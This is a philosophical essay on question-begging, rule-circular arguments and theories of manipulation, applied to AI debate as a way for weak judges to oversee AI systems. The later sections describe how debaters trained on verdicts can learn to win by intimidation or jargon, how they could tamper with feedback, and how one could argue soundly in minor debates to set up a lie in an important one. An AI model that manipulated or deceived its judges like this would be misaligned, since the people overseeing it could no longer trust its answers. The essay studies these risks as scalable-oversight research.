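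Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, defines question-begging using an imaginary reasoner, a "never-failing minimally competent knower". A valid argument begs the question if it could not possibly help this reasoner to know more. The argument about the president fails this test, and Euler's proof should pass. But the test does not show whether a proof will help an actual judge, because a judge who cannot follow one of the steps is no closer to knowing the conclusion.

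### Failing to justify and failing to persuade

An argument may fail to convince a listener because it gives no good reason, or because the listener cannot use the reason it gives. James Pryor (2004) used this distinction to defend G. E. Moore's notorious argument that, since he had hands, an external world existed.

Pryor thinks that Moore's experience of seeing his hands justifies him in believing that he has hands, even without prior proof of an external world, and that his argument passes this justification on to the conclusion that an external world exists. In Pryor's view, the argument fails only against someone who already doubts the conclusion, such as a sceptic. Even if the doubt is unfounded, that person cannot rationally rely on what they seem to see until they have dealt with it. In *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, Martin Davies quotes Pryor's remark that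 such doubts make the belief irrational. Crispin Wright thinks instead that the experience supports "I have hands" only for someone who already has a warrant for believing in an external world, so the argument cannot supply that warrant.

Alice could run into either kind of failure in the medical test example, where she answers 17% and Bob answers 95%. If the judge doesn't know Bayes' rule, citing it gives the judge no reason to believe her answer. Another judge may know the rule and why it works, but find 17% so implausible that it refuses to apply the rule here. This second judge already has reason to accept everything Alice assumes, though she may still want to persuade it, perhaps by explaining why 95% is so tempting.

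Lander University's *Petitio Principii* similarly treats circular argument as an epistemic failure and begging the question as a dialectical one, meaning a failure in an exchange with someone else. Hazlett (2006) goes further in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*. He agrees with several other philosophers that a person may reason permissibly and still be unable to present that reasoning as an argument without begging the question. He therefore proposes a purely pragmatic definition of the fault that doesn't refer to justification. On any of these views, Alice can be fully justified in believing 17% and still have given the judge a poor argument for it.

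### When the missing piece is an inference

In the examples so far, the listener lacks a reason to accept a premise. A listener can also accept every premise and still fail to see that the conclusion follows. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why it doesn't help to add a further premise that the conclusion follows from the others.

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof by Euclid:

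- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks it to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and again does not accept Z. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

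The Tortoise believes everything Achilles tells it but never infers anything from it, and no number of extra beliefs can make up for that. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, describes believing that a rule is valid and being disposed to reason by it as different kinds of state. His main example is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q".

Saul Kripke developed a related problem in the 1970s. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote his example of a person who does not see that a universal statement implies its instances, but who will accept whatever Kripke tells him about logic. Suppose Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. This is itself a universal statement, so to apply it to "all ravens are black", the person has to derive an instance from it, which he cannot do. *Changing Our Logic* (2023) gives Romina Padró's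 general formulation. Someone who already infers in accordance with certain basic principles has no need to adopt them, and no one else can adopt them.

According to *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, philosophers disagree about what exactly this argument concludes and whether anyone has established that conclusion. *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) holds that Kripke's version depends on natural but resistible assumptions, but that a similar problem remains for a significant class of basic principles.

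Bayes' rule is not one of these basic principles. Stating modus ponens to a judge who lacked it would achieve nothing, but a judge who has never heard of Bayes' rule can still follow an instruction to put numbers into the formula, because that takes only arithmetic and the ability to apply a general statement to a case. By stating the rule, Alice turns the missing inference into a missing premise, that the formula gives the right answer. The judge can now draw the conclusion, but still needs a reason to believe the premise.

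### Defending a rule by using it

Alice might try to supply that reason by arguing for her rule. But any argument for a basic rule is likely to use that rule. Boghossian's example is an argument for modus ponens from the meaning of "if". Suppose that "p" and "if p, then q" are both true. By the meaning of "if", when both of these are true, so is "q". Therefore "q" is true. The last step is an instance of modus ponens.

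Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular. At least one of its steps follows the rule that the argument is meant to support, although its conclusion is not among its premises. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, gives a simple example: Mom says that modus ponens is valid; if Mom says that it is valid, then it is valid; therefore, it is valid.

Dummett argued that the value of an argument that uses the rule it defends depends on its purpose. He first took up the question in his essay *The Justification of Deduction* (1973). According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), that essay distinguishes several levels of justification, the deepest of which aims to explain how deduction can be both legitimate and a source of knowledge. In his later book, Dummett contrasts explanation with what he calls suasive argument, which aims to persuade someone who doubts the rule. The doubter will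 reject the step that uses the rule. A philosopher who already trusts the rule and wants to understand why it holds can accept that step and learn something, because the argument could have failed. An argument that lists its conclusion among its premises cannot fail, and Dummett concludes that it neither proves nor explains anything.

Boghossian says of arguing for modus ponens to someone who doubts it, "I have certainly begged your question". But he thinks the argument can still justify belief in modus ponens for someone who does not doubt it. Otherwise, nobody could be justified in believing the basic principles of logic, since every argument for them uses some of them. He therefore rejects the idea that a genuine reason must be accessible from every point of view, and distinguishes suasive reasons, which can move a doubter, from non-suasive ones.

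Rule-circular arguments can also support bad rules. Boghossian discusses "tonk", an invented connective with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Together these rules allow anyone to infer any claim from any other, but someone who already reasoned with them could write out a justification for them.

Bob could do the same for his method of subtracting the false-alarm rate from 100%. Suppose a panel of examiners passes only 5% of unsound methods, and it has passed Bob's. Bob subtracts 5% from 100% and concludes that his method is 95% likely to be sound. He has used the method to defend itself, and in doing so has confused the share of unsound methods that pass with the share of passing methods that are unsound. A judge who already reasons as Bob does will find this convincing.

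To exclude bad rules, Boghossian accepts rule-circular support only for rules that help to fix the meaning of a word, as modus ponens does for "if". This is meant to exclude the rules for "tonk", which do not give it a coherent meaning. Dogramaci doubts that even the argument for modus ponens succeeds. He compares it with an argument for a rule that is sensible but not valid: if 99.999% of Fs are Gs and m is an F, infer that m is a G. The rule fails when F is "person", G is "someone other than Ringo Starr" and m is Ringo Starr. Yet a reasoner could follow steps parallel to those for modus ponens, applying the rule to an arbitrary case and then generalising, to conclude that it is always valid. Whoever is right about modus ponens, a debater who defends a disputed rule by using it gives the judge no way to choose between that rule and the opponent's.

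### How much the judge must know about its own rules

Requiring the judge to prove that each of its inferences is valid would be too demanding. In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), an exchange with Timothy Williamson, Boghossian imagines checking a concert schedule. He reasons that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing, and that today is the 20th, so she is playing. If he first had to establish that this inference was valid by applying the general truth that all modus ponens inferences are valid, he would need another modus ponens inference, and would have to establish that one too, much as in Carroll's story. Boghossian concludes that some reasoning must be blind but blameless, meaning that a person can be entitled to it without being able to show that it is valid.

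It is not enough for a step to be valid either. Suppose someone learns that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, as Andrew Wiles showed when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But a person who does not know of the proof and has not checked the numbers is not justified in making it. A debater can therefore ask a judge to take a step that the judge is not justified in taking, even though the conclusion is certain to be true.

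Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to their basic rules. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, concede that justifications must end somewhere, but find it unsatisfactory to stop there. Gilbert Harman holds that people may keep the beliefs and methods they start with until they meet a serious challenge, a view Boghossian discusses and rejects. On Harman's view, the judge in the medical example may trust its subtraction method until it meets a serious reason for doubt. If entitlement requires more, the judge was never entitled to the method, however natural it seemed.

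### What a debater owes a judge who lacks a rule

Dummett holds that when two people dispute a logical law, each should ideally argue using only laws that the other accepts. He admits that this is often only partly attainable. The ideal is still a useful guide for debaters, because many unfamiliar rules follow from familiar ones.

Dummett gives an example from formal logic, ∃x∀y(P(y) → P(x)). Applied to drinkers in a pub with at least one person in it, the formula says that there is somebody of whom the following is true: if anyone in the pub is drinking, then that person is. Most people find this absurd at first. It does no good to repeat it in technical language, because the technical version is no more obvious. Dummett would divide it into two cases:

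1. If somebody is drinking, choose that person. The person is drinking, so the statement holds.
2. If nobody is drinking, choose anyone. The statement makes a demand only if someone is drinking, so again it holds.

A beginner who has never seen the formula can follow this using a few rules they already accept, such as that either somebody is drinking or nobody is.

Whether such a route exists depends on why the judge disagrees. Boghossian imagines a man who believes that a spaceship behind a comet will come down and carry him away. The man may lack evidence, reason badly from standards that he and Boghossian share, or hold different fundamental standards. In the last case, perhaps no argument could move either of them. The judge in the medical example, by contrast, already accepts that the chance that a random person who tests positive is ill equals the share of people testing positive who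 are ill. It only miscalculates that share, so Alice can show it the correct calculation.

If no such derivation exists, Alice might teach the judge the rule through examples and practice. The adoption problem concerns people who try to adopt a rule by accepting a statement of it, so it does not show that training must fail. But training gives the judge a new habit without first giving it a reason to think the habit is good. Bob could teach his subtraction method the same way, and the judge would be equally confident afterwards.

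Adopting a new word can commit someone to an unsupported inference. Boghossian invents the word "flurg" with two rules: every elliptic equation is flurg, and everything flurg corresponds to a modular form (a kind of mathematical function). Anyone who adopts the word has accepted a deep theorem that Wiles had to prove on the way to Fermat's. Bob could similarly call everyone with a positive result a "confirmed case" and then point out that confirmed cases are ill. A judge that accepts the term has accepted that positive results mean illness before hearing an argument for it. So when a debater introduces a concept that the judge lacks, the judge needs to be able to use the word without accepting the disputed answer.

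### A definition for weaker judges

The following definition is a reconstruction. It combines elements of the accounts above, and none of the philosophers discussed here proposed it in this form. An argument for a conclusion C begs the question against a judge if:

1. a debater offers it to that judge as a reason to accept C while C is in dispute;
2. the argument depends on some premise or inferential step, S; and
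3. apart from C itself and the debater's bare word, the judge has no reason within its reach to accept S.

The first condition comes from Jackson and Sinnott-Armstrong, who hold that whether an argument begs the question depends on what someone uses it to do. The second covers steps as well as premises, as Boghossian's discussion of modus ponens requires. The third makes the fault relative to a person, as Sanford did, but it concerns the judge's reasons rather than its consent, so a judge cannot make an argument question-begging just by refusing to accept it.

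A reason is within the judge's reach if the judge can use it at that point in the debate. It may come from the judge's background knowledge or from the debate itself, as with a verified quotation, a derivation the judge can follow, or a concession by an opponent who would have gained by objecting. A basic rule of reasoning is within reach if the judge already reasons by it and is entitled to do so. A debater's bare word does not count, because the opponent can assert the opposite. A record of reliability might give a speaker's word more weight, but a judge who accepts a step because of that record is relying on the speaker, which is a different standard of legitimacy.

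The definition is broader than Sanford's in one respect. Philosophers often distinguish a circular premise from one that merely lacks support, but the definition covers both because neither gives the judge any additional reason to believe the conclusion.

The case is harder when the judge has a good reason but isn't using it. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) rejects Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's proposal that a question-begging argument can sometimes make a belief reasonable if the listener has independent reasons for the premises but has failed to reason from them. Hearing Alice's formula might prompt a judge to count the patients for itself. The judge would then have a good reason to accept 17%, but that reason would come from its own counting, and Alice could not expect the next judge to do the same.

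### Applying the definition to the medical test

When Alice cites Bayes' rule, the judge has only her word that the formula gives the probability in question. The judge also finds 95% natural, so the formula's answer of 17% looks like evidence against the formula. To trust the formula over its own answer, the judge would already need some reason to think that an answer near 17% could be right. The argument therefore begs the question against this judge, although it would not against an epidemiologist.

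When Alice counts people, the judge can check every step for itself, and nothing in the argument depends on 17% until the final division.

Alice can then use the count to justify the formula. Dividing her 99 true positives and 594 total positives by the 10,000 people gives 0.0099 and 0.0594, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule. The judge can now see what the formula does, so Alice may cite it in the next case without begging the question.

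Bob's argument is harder to classify, because the judge finds his subtraction obvious. If Harman is right, the judge may rely on this step until Alice challenges it, so Bob does not beg the question. On a stricter view, finding a step obvious is no reason to accept it, so Bob does beg the question. Either way, this standard is not enough by itself, because a judge can have an accessible reason to accept something false. The judge also needs a capable opponent to show it the mistake.

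### Begging the question and manipulating the judge

An argument can beg the question without deceiving anyone. Alice might say that she has no time to justify the formula she is about to use, but that anyone who accepts it should answer 17%. She has then told the judge exactly which step lacks support. The judge might still take the formula on trust and vote for her, but whichever way it votes, she has not misled it about the problem. Her argument is inadequate for its purpose, but it would be strange to call it manipulative.

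Alice could also manipulate the judge with an argument that begs no question, because the definition concerns the reasons an argument makes available, and a judge can change its mind without using any of them. Suppose she counts the patients correctly, then adds that every other judge saw the answer at once and that the audience is starting to laugh. The judge could reach the answer from the count alone. But if it stops checking and agrees out of shame, the count has played no part in changing its mind. A transcript might not reveal this, since a judge who followed the count would vote the same way.

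The two faults often occur together, because pressure is an easy way to get a judge to accept an unsupported step. Alice's appeal to what any competent epidemiologist knows has both. Even if Bob points out the missing support, the judge may still feel foolish for disagreeing with her.

### Whether a judge's ignorance can veto sound reasoning

The main objection to this standard is that it rejects good arguments because of what the judge doesn't know. Bayes' rule, for example, is correct even if the judge has never heard of it. The less a judge knows, the more arguments beg the question against it, and people want to use debate where judges know least. Training with this standard could also teach debaters to replace their best reasoning with arguments that happen to suit an uninformed judge, even if those arguments are less reliable.

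Part of the reply is that the standard applies to how a debater uses an argument, not to the quality of the argument itself. Biro and Siegel distinguish arguments as abstract objects from the activity of arguing, which usually aims to get an audience to accept something it does not yet believe. Alice's calculation is a good argument in the first sense. The judge's ignorance bears only on whether offering that calculation to this judge is a good way of arguing. That ignorance gives the judge no reason to think the formula is wrong, let alone to vote for Bob. It does give Alice a reason to offer something else, which she can easily do in the medical example.

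The standard also gives a stubborn judge less power than the objection suggests. A judge cannot block an argument by rejecting Bayes' rule because 17% sounds wrong, if it knows the rule, or by refusing to follow a count that it could follow. In both cases the judge is able to see the reason for the conclusion. An argument fails the standard only when the judge lacks the resources to do so, and a debater can often make up for that lack during the debate.

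This reply works less well when the judge cannot reach the conclusion from anything it already accepts. Suppose the question is whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and the judge knows only school mathematics. Any complete proof Alice could fit into the debate would contain steps that the judge has no reason to accept. In Boghossian's terms, she can have a conclusive reason that cannot persuade this judge. A verdict in her favour would be right, but by this standard she could not win it legitimately by argument. A defender of the standard can accept this and say that the judge should abstain. Anyone who wants the judge to decide such questions must let it rely on something other than reasons it can use for itself.

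## The view that legitimacy depends on how the judge's mind is changed

If the judge ignored Alice's correct count and voted for her out of shame, her win would still be legitimate under a standard based only on which reasons an argument makes available. On another view, legitimacy depends on how the judge's mind was changed, so her win would be illegitimate if that process was manipulative.

Anyone who holds this view needs an account of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, revised in March 2026, describes several, and each faces counterexamples.

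### Bypassing reason

Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, but defining it as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning would exclude most real tactics. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked as people imagine, because a message to drink Coke would change what viewers buy without entering their deliberation. But someone who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip still deliberates. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. His plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he shares their values.

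A wider definition that counted every non-rational influence as manipulation would include things that don't seem manipulative. One example is showing people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. Another is dressing well for an interview, which is a non-rational influence because one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is usually like.

Massimo Renzo (2025) proposes that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. The victim may then do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This explains what is wrong with voting out of shame, since the judge gives the right answer for a reason unrelated to the patients. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers use several notions of a reason, and the account is hard to assess without knowing which one it uses. The choice matters when the judge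 is weak, because Alice may have a conclusive reason for her answer that the judge cannot recognise.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. The definition covers tactics that exploit unconscious biases. It separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly.

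Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that people sometimes manipulate each other in plain view. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car buyer notices that the salesman is appealing to his pride, the definition implies that the salesman didn't manipulate him, even though the salesman behaved as he would have with a less observant customer.

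Another of Klenk's examples suggests that manipulation need not be hidden, so Bob may not be able to stop it just by describing it to the judge. Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but they still make her doubt her plans. Experiments are needed to test whether judges can discount a tactic once an opponent has exposed it.

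### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something of little relevance. The account fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. It fits less well when someone threatens to sulk unless they get their way, because the threat may be sincere and the person who gives in may be right that resisting isn't worth the trouble.

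Other philosophers describe such cases as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) imagine a patient who is not convinced a drug is the best option but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. But pressure cannot explain every case, since a manipulator can misdirect someone without pressuring them.

Joel Rudinow (1978) covered both kinds of case by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both induce a mistake, since trickery produces a faulty mental state and pressure makes people act against their better judgement. Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, which a case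 can have to varying degrees. Barnhill argues that for many purposes it is enough to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. The designer of a debate could do this without settling the definition.

### Indifference to reasons

Gorin argues that people can manipulate with good arguments. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To gain her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She had good reasons for everything she came to believe, but if she found the plan in his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her. Gorin also imagines a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming but argues persuasively for whatever policies are popular, which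 may even be the right ones. After winning, she pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. In Gorin's view, manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they use good reasons when those work best.

Klenk defines manipulation by this indifference. A manipulator uses a method to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons they have for doing so. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed none. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but prefers "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because manipulators often plan carefully. The definition covers both trickery and pressure, whether or not the target notices.

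Klenk's account may count too many things as manipulation. A job applicant chooses a suit for its effect, whether or not it reveals any reason to hire them. Parents get small children to do things by whatever method works. Klenk accepts that these parents act manipulatively, because he does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition. But if manipulation can be harmless, calling an argument manipulative does not show that it is illegitimate without a further account of which kinds of manipulation a judge should object to.

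### What the accounts imply about Alice's jargon

The table compares Alice's speech about what any competent epidemiologist knows with her count of the patients, assuming she chose each only because it would win.

| Account of manipulation | Alice uses jargon to intimidate the judge | Alice counts the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason altogether | Not manipulative, since the judge thinks about what she says | Not manipulative |
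| Hidden influence | Manipulative if the judge cannot easily tell that embarrassment is moving it | Not manipulative |
| Trickery | Manipulative if the judge comes to believe that it could never assess the question | Not manipulative |
| Pressure | Manipulative, since disagreeing means looking incompetent | Not manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative | Manipulative |

Pressure is the most obvious fault, and the judge is much like the patient who does not want to upset the doctor. Under the trickery account, there is also a less obvious fault. This judge could follow a count of the patients, so if Alice's speech convinces it that only an epidemiologist could assess the question, it now has a true belief about the disease but a false one about its own abilities.

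The indifference account is the only one on which the count is also illegitimate, so it is a poor guide for a judge deciding which arguments to trust.

### Definitions for AI systems

Philosophers mostly had human manipulators in mind, while AI researchers have looked for definitions they can apply to a system's training and behaviour. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls a system's communication manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons: the communication bypassed their deliberation, it gave them a faulty mental state, or the system pressured them by imposing a penalty. The requirement that the system benefit, for example through a higher reward, separates manipulation that training encourages from mere error. The definition is deliberately broad, and the paper concedes that it might include a moving story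 or a joke that briefly misleads its audience.

Every win in a debate benefits the winner, so whether a win was manipulative depends entirely on why the judge voted that way. A particular concern in the paper is feedback tampering, where a system manipulates people into giving it better feedback. When a debate is used for training, the verdict is the feedback, so a debater who manipulates the judge is tampering with feedback.

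*Alignment of Language Agents* also discusses debate directly. It warns that people are sometimes easier to convince of a simple lie than of a complicated truth, and that the greater theoretical power of debate might also produce more convincing and more deceptive systems. The paper still favours having systems that can debate, in the hope that what people find convincing will correlate well with what is true. That hope is least secure when the judge is weak.

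In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation can vary: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Every debater has this incentive because its reward depends on the judge's verdict. A system has intent, in this sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One sign of intent is that the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For instance, Alice might use jargon on novices but switch to counting for judges who ignore jargon.

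Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The judge knows that both debaters want its vote, but may not know what in their messages sways it. Asking the judge may not help, because people can be wrong about what influenced them, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. One proposal measures harm by comparing how well off people are with how well off they would have been without the system's action. By this measure, Alice's intimidation may benefit a judge who would otherwise have answered 95%.

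Carroll and colleagues find problems with each dimension. A system may never learn to manipulate even if it has an incentive to, and it could manipulate by chance without one. But they expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. If they are right, a designer should examine what the rules of a debate reward as well as what the debaters say.

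### Whether every debater manipulates

Training on verdicts selects a debater's messages for their effect on the judge's vote. By Klenk's definition, this seems to make every debater manipulative, including one who is right and counts the patients correctly. Klenk reasons the same way about YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which offers people videos to keep them watching rather than to show them reasons to watch. He admits that the view risks classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

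Making debaters indifferent to the outcome would not help. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews ways to distinguish manipulation from good counsel in AI systems and finds none of them adequate. One is to build a system that has no preference about what people end up wanting. The essay objects that a system indifferent to what people end up believing could not explain anything new and unintuitive to them, because a good explainer notices confusion and works to clear it up. So a teacher also tries to change minds, but unlike a debater, who only needs the judge's vote, a teacher wants the listener to understand why the conclusion is true.

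Defenders of debate can reply that the protocol as a whole is designed to reach the truth, even if its debaters are indifferent to it. A court hears both sides, forbids some tactics and leaves the decision to someone impartial, so the better case has a good chance of winning even though each lawyer may want only to win. Kovařík and Carey's model of debate has a similar structure. Each debater's reward depends on how close its answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with its opponent's answer. The correct answer is used only to measure how good the debate's design is, by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both sides play optimally.

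Klenk's 2024 version of his account gives this reply some support. In that version, the test is what explains the choice of a method, and the explanation can be the method's function even if nobody intended it. Suppose that under the rules of a debate, messages win because they show the judge good reasons, and that training reinforces winning messages. Then Alice counts the patients partly because counting reveals a reason.

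But the reply works only if the rules have this effect. Good intentions are not enough, since someone who trains a single adviser on a judge's approval may want the truth just as much. It depends on whether the debaters would switch to intimidation if it started to work better than counting. If they would, they were giving good reasons only because this judge happened to respond to them.

A protocol can also lead a judge to true verdicts by means other than reasons. If honest debaters happened to be better at intimidation, they could frighten the judge into the right verdict every time. The debate would have no error by Kovařík and Carey's measure, but it would be manipulative by almost any account.

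A better reply to the charge against debaters starts from Klenk's own point that his definition specifies when someone acts manipulatively, but not what it is for the other person to have been manipulated. Alice may be indifferent to reasons and still count the patients, and the judge may change its mind because it followed the count. Her motive does not make the count a worse reason. So the legitimacy of a single verdict depends more on how the judge's mind was changed than on the debater's motive.

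Alice's indifference is still a reason to be careful in other debates. As with Gorin's planned lie, a debater could argue soundly in a hundred minor debates so that the judge will believe it when it lies in an important one.

### Debaters without intentions

A debater that has no intentions might still manipulate a judge, since it is doubtful that manipulation strictly requires intent, even in people. Kate Manne (2014) describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron (2014) requires only that a manipulator aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how they do it. Young children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated intentions.

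For AI systems, *Alignment of Language Agents* drops the requirement of intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could instead attribute an intention to a system based on its designers' or users' intentions, the product's purpose, or the effects that were foreseeable. Relying on foreseeable effects would resemble the legal standard of negligence. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that technology can manipulate people because manipulated behaviour is explained by an injustice, which need not involve anyone's intentions. Some philosophers say instead that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence merely resembles manipulation.

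This disagreement hardly affects whether a verdict is legitimate. If a message shames the judge into voting for 17%, the judge has no more reason to believe that answer if a program generated the message than if a person planned it. Intentions matter more for deciding who is to blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictably those systems behave.

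### True conclusions reached by manipulation

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one common view, the lives saved outweigh the wrong, but it would still have been better to get the answer some other way. Gorin discusses a severely depressed patient who struggles to make the decision that her own considered judgement supports. Her doctor frames the options so that she makes it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing wrong, because the depression has made her less able to respond to reasons and she has good reason to make the decision.

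The same defence is harder to make for Alice's jargon, even if the judge could not follow any argument for 17% and someone's treatment depended on the verdict. The doctor knows which decision the patient's own judgement supports, but the people who set the rules of a debate usually don't know which answer is right. They therefore cannot allow manipulation only in favour of the truth, and if they let Alice intimidate the judge, they must let Bob do it too. In the medical example, the defence doesn't apply to Alice at all, because the judge can follow the count.

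A judge who gives the right answer out of embarrassment also cannot explain it to the patient or work out the next case alone. Someone who urgently needs a single number might accept that limitation. A true conclusion can therefore be acceptable as advice even when the judge reached it for a bad reason.

A correct verdict won with jargon is much harder to accept as a training signal than as an answer, because training also reinforces the method. Suppose that, against a certain opponent, a debater who uses jargon wins 80% of her debates whether she is right or wrong. When she uses counting instead, she wins 75% when she is right and 20% when she is wrong. If the experimenters give her the right answer half the time, she wins 80% of her debates overall with jargon and 47.5% with counting. Training on verdicts will therefore favour jargon, even though half of her wins with it are for false answers,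 compared with about a fifth of her wins with counting.

Checking the answers would not solve the problem. Even if the trainers could withhold the reward whenever Alice won with a false answer, she would earn it in 40% of her debates if she used jargon and in 37.5% if she counted. Training would still teach her to intimidate the judge, even though every verdict the trainers rewarded would be correct. To teach her to count, they would have to penalise the intimidation itself or find rules under which she loses when she uses it.

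## Whose perspective sets the standard: the actual judge or a better-placed one

On a fourth view of legitimacy, an argument is legitimate if the same judge would still accept its effect with more information, more time or greater reasoning ability. For example, a judge who can't follow Bayes' rule during a debate might accept it after a week with a good textbook, and this view goes by that later acceptance. The judge's ignorance then doesn't count against sound reasoning, though it can under the rule against begging the question. A trick also doesn't become legitimate just because the judge falls for it.

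A standard set by a better-placed judge depends on how that judge is described. If the description is loose, each debater can claim that the better-placed judge would take their side.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

The most detailed description comes from Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). He wanted a standard for AI-generated text that covers true but misleading statements, such as a politician's remark that "some people" may pay higher taxes under a plan that raises everyone's. He also wanted the standard to avoid the question of what an AI system believes or intends, and to measure people's beliefs against what they would themselves endorse rather than what is true or good.

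He makes this last choice because a standard based on truth or rational belief would permit paternalism. Under such a standard, a system could hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to exercise. In practice, the system's developers or regulators would have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people.

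On Tarsney's account, a person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question if they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. They have access to public records but not to every relevant fact, their time is limited, and they may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions this modest so that experimenters could roughly reproduce them and see what a person concludes.

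A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move their behaviour further from what they would endorse in those conditions. "Endorse" here means that the better-informed version of a person would advise the actual person to hold that belief or act that way, given the actual person's circumstances. For example, a fully informed person would have no reason to look anything up, but could still advise their less informed self to do so before acting.

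### Applying the test to a debate

Tarsney's test needs three measurements, which one can reconstruct for the medical example as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. Ask the judge, before Alice speaks, how likely it is that 17% is the right answer and not 95%. The judge says 0.3.
2. Ask again after Alice counts the patients. The judge says 0.8.
3. Find out what probability the judge would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose it is 0.9.
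4. Compare the distances. The judge was 0.6 away from the belief it would endorse and is now 0.1 away, so the count was not deceptive.

If Bob's subtraction lowers the judge's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the distance grows from 0.6 to 0.8. His argument is then deceptive even if he sincerely believes it. The definition concerns what a statement tends to do, so one would need to repeat the measurements with many judges.

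A debater can also deceive while arguing for the right side. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 on another question and would endorse 0.6, but a brilliant speech pushes the judge to 0.95. The gap between the judge's view and the one it would endorse has grown from 0.1 to 0.35. A vote for one side or the other hides this, because the judge votes the same way at 0.6 and at 0.95.

If Alice's jargon also raises the judge's probability from 0.3 to 0.8, she passes the test on this question just as she did by counting. Tarsney accepts such results because he cares about what people end up believing. The definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* refers to bypassing deliberation, and he objects that a system might do this harmlessly, for instance by being so trustworthy that people believe it without deliberating.

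However, the test applies to one question at a time. If Alice's jargon also gives the judge a false belief about its own abilities, she is deceptive about those abilities, although not about the disease. Anyone who applies the test to a debate therefore has to choose which of the judge's beliefs to measure.

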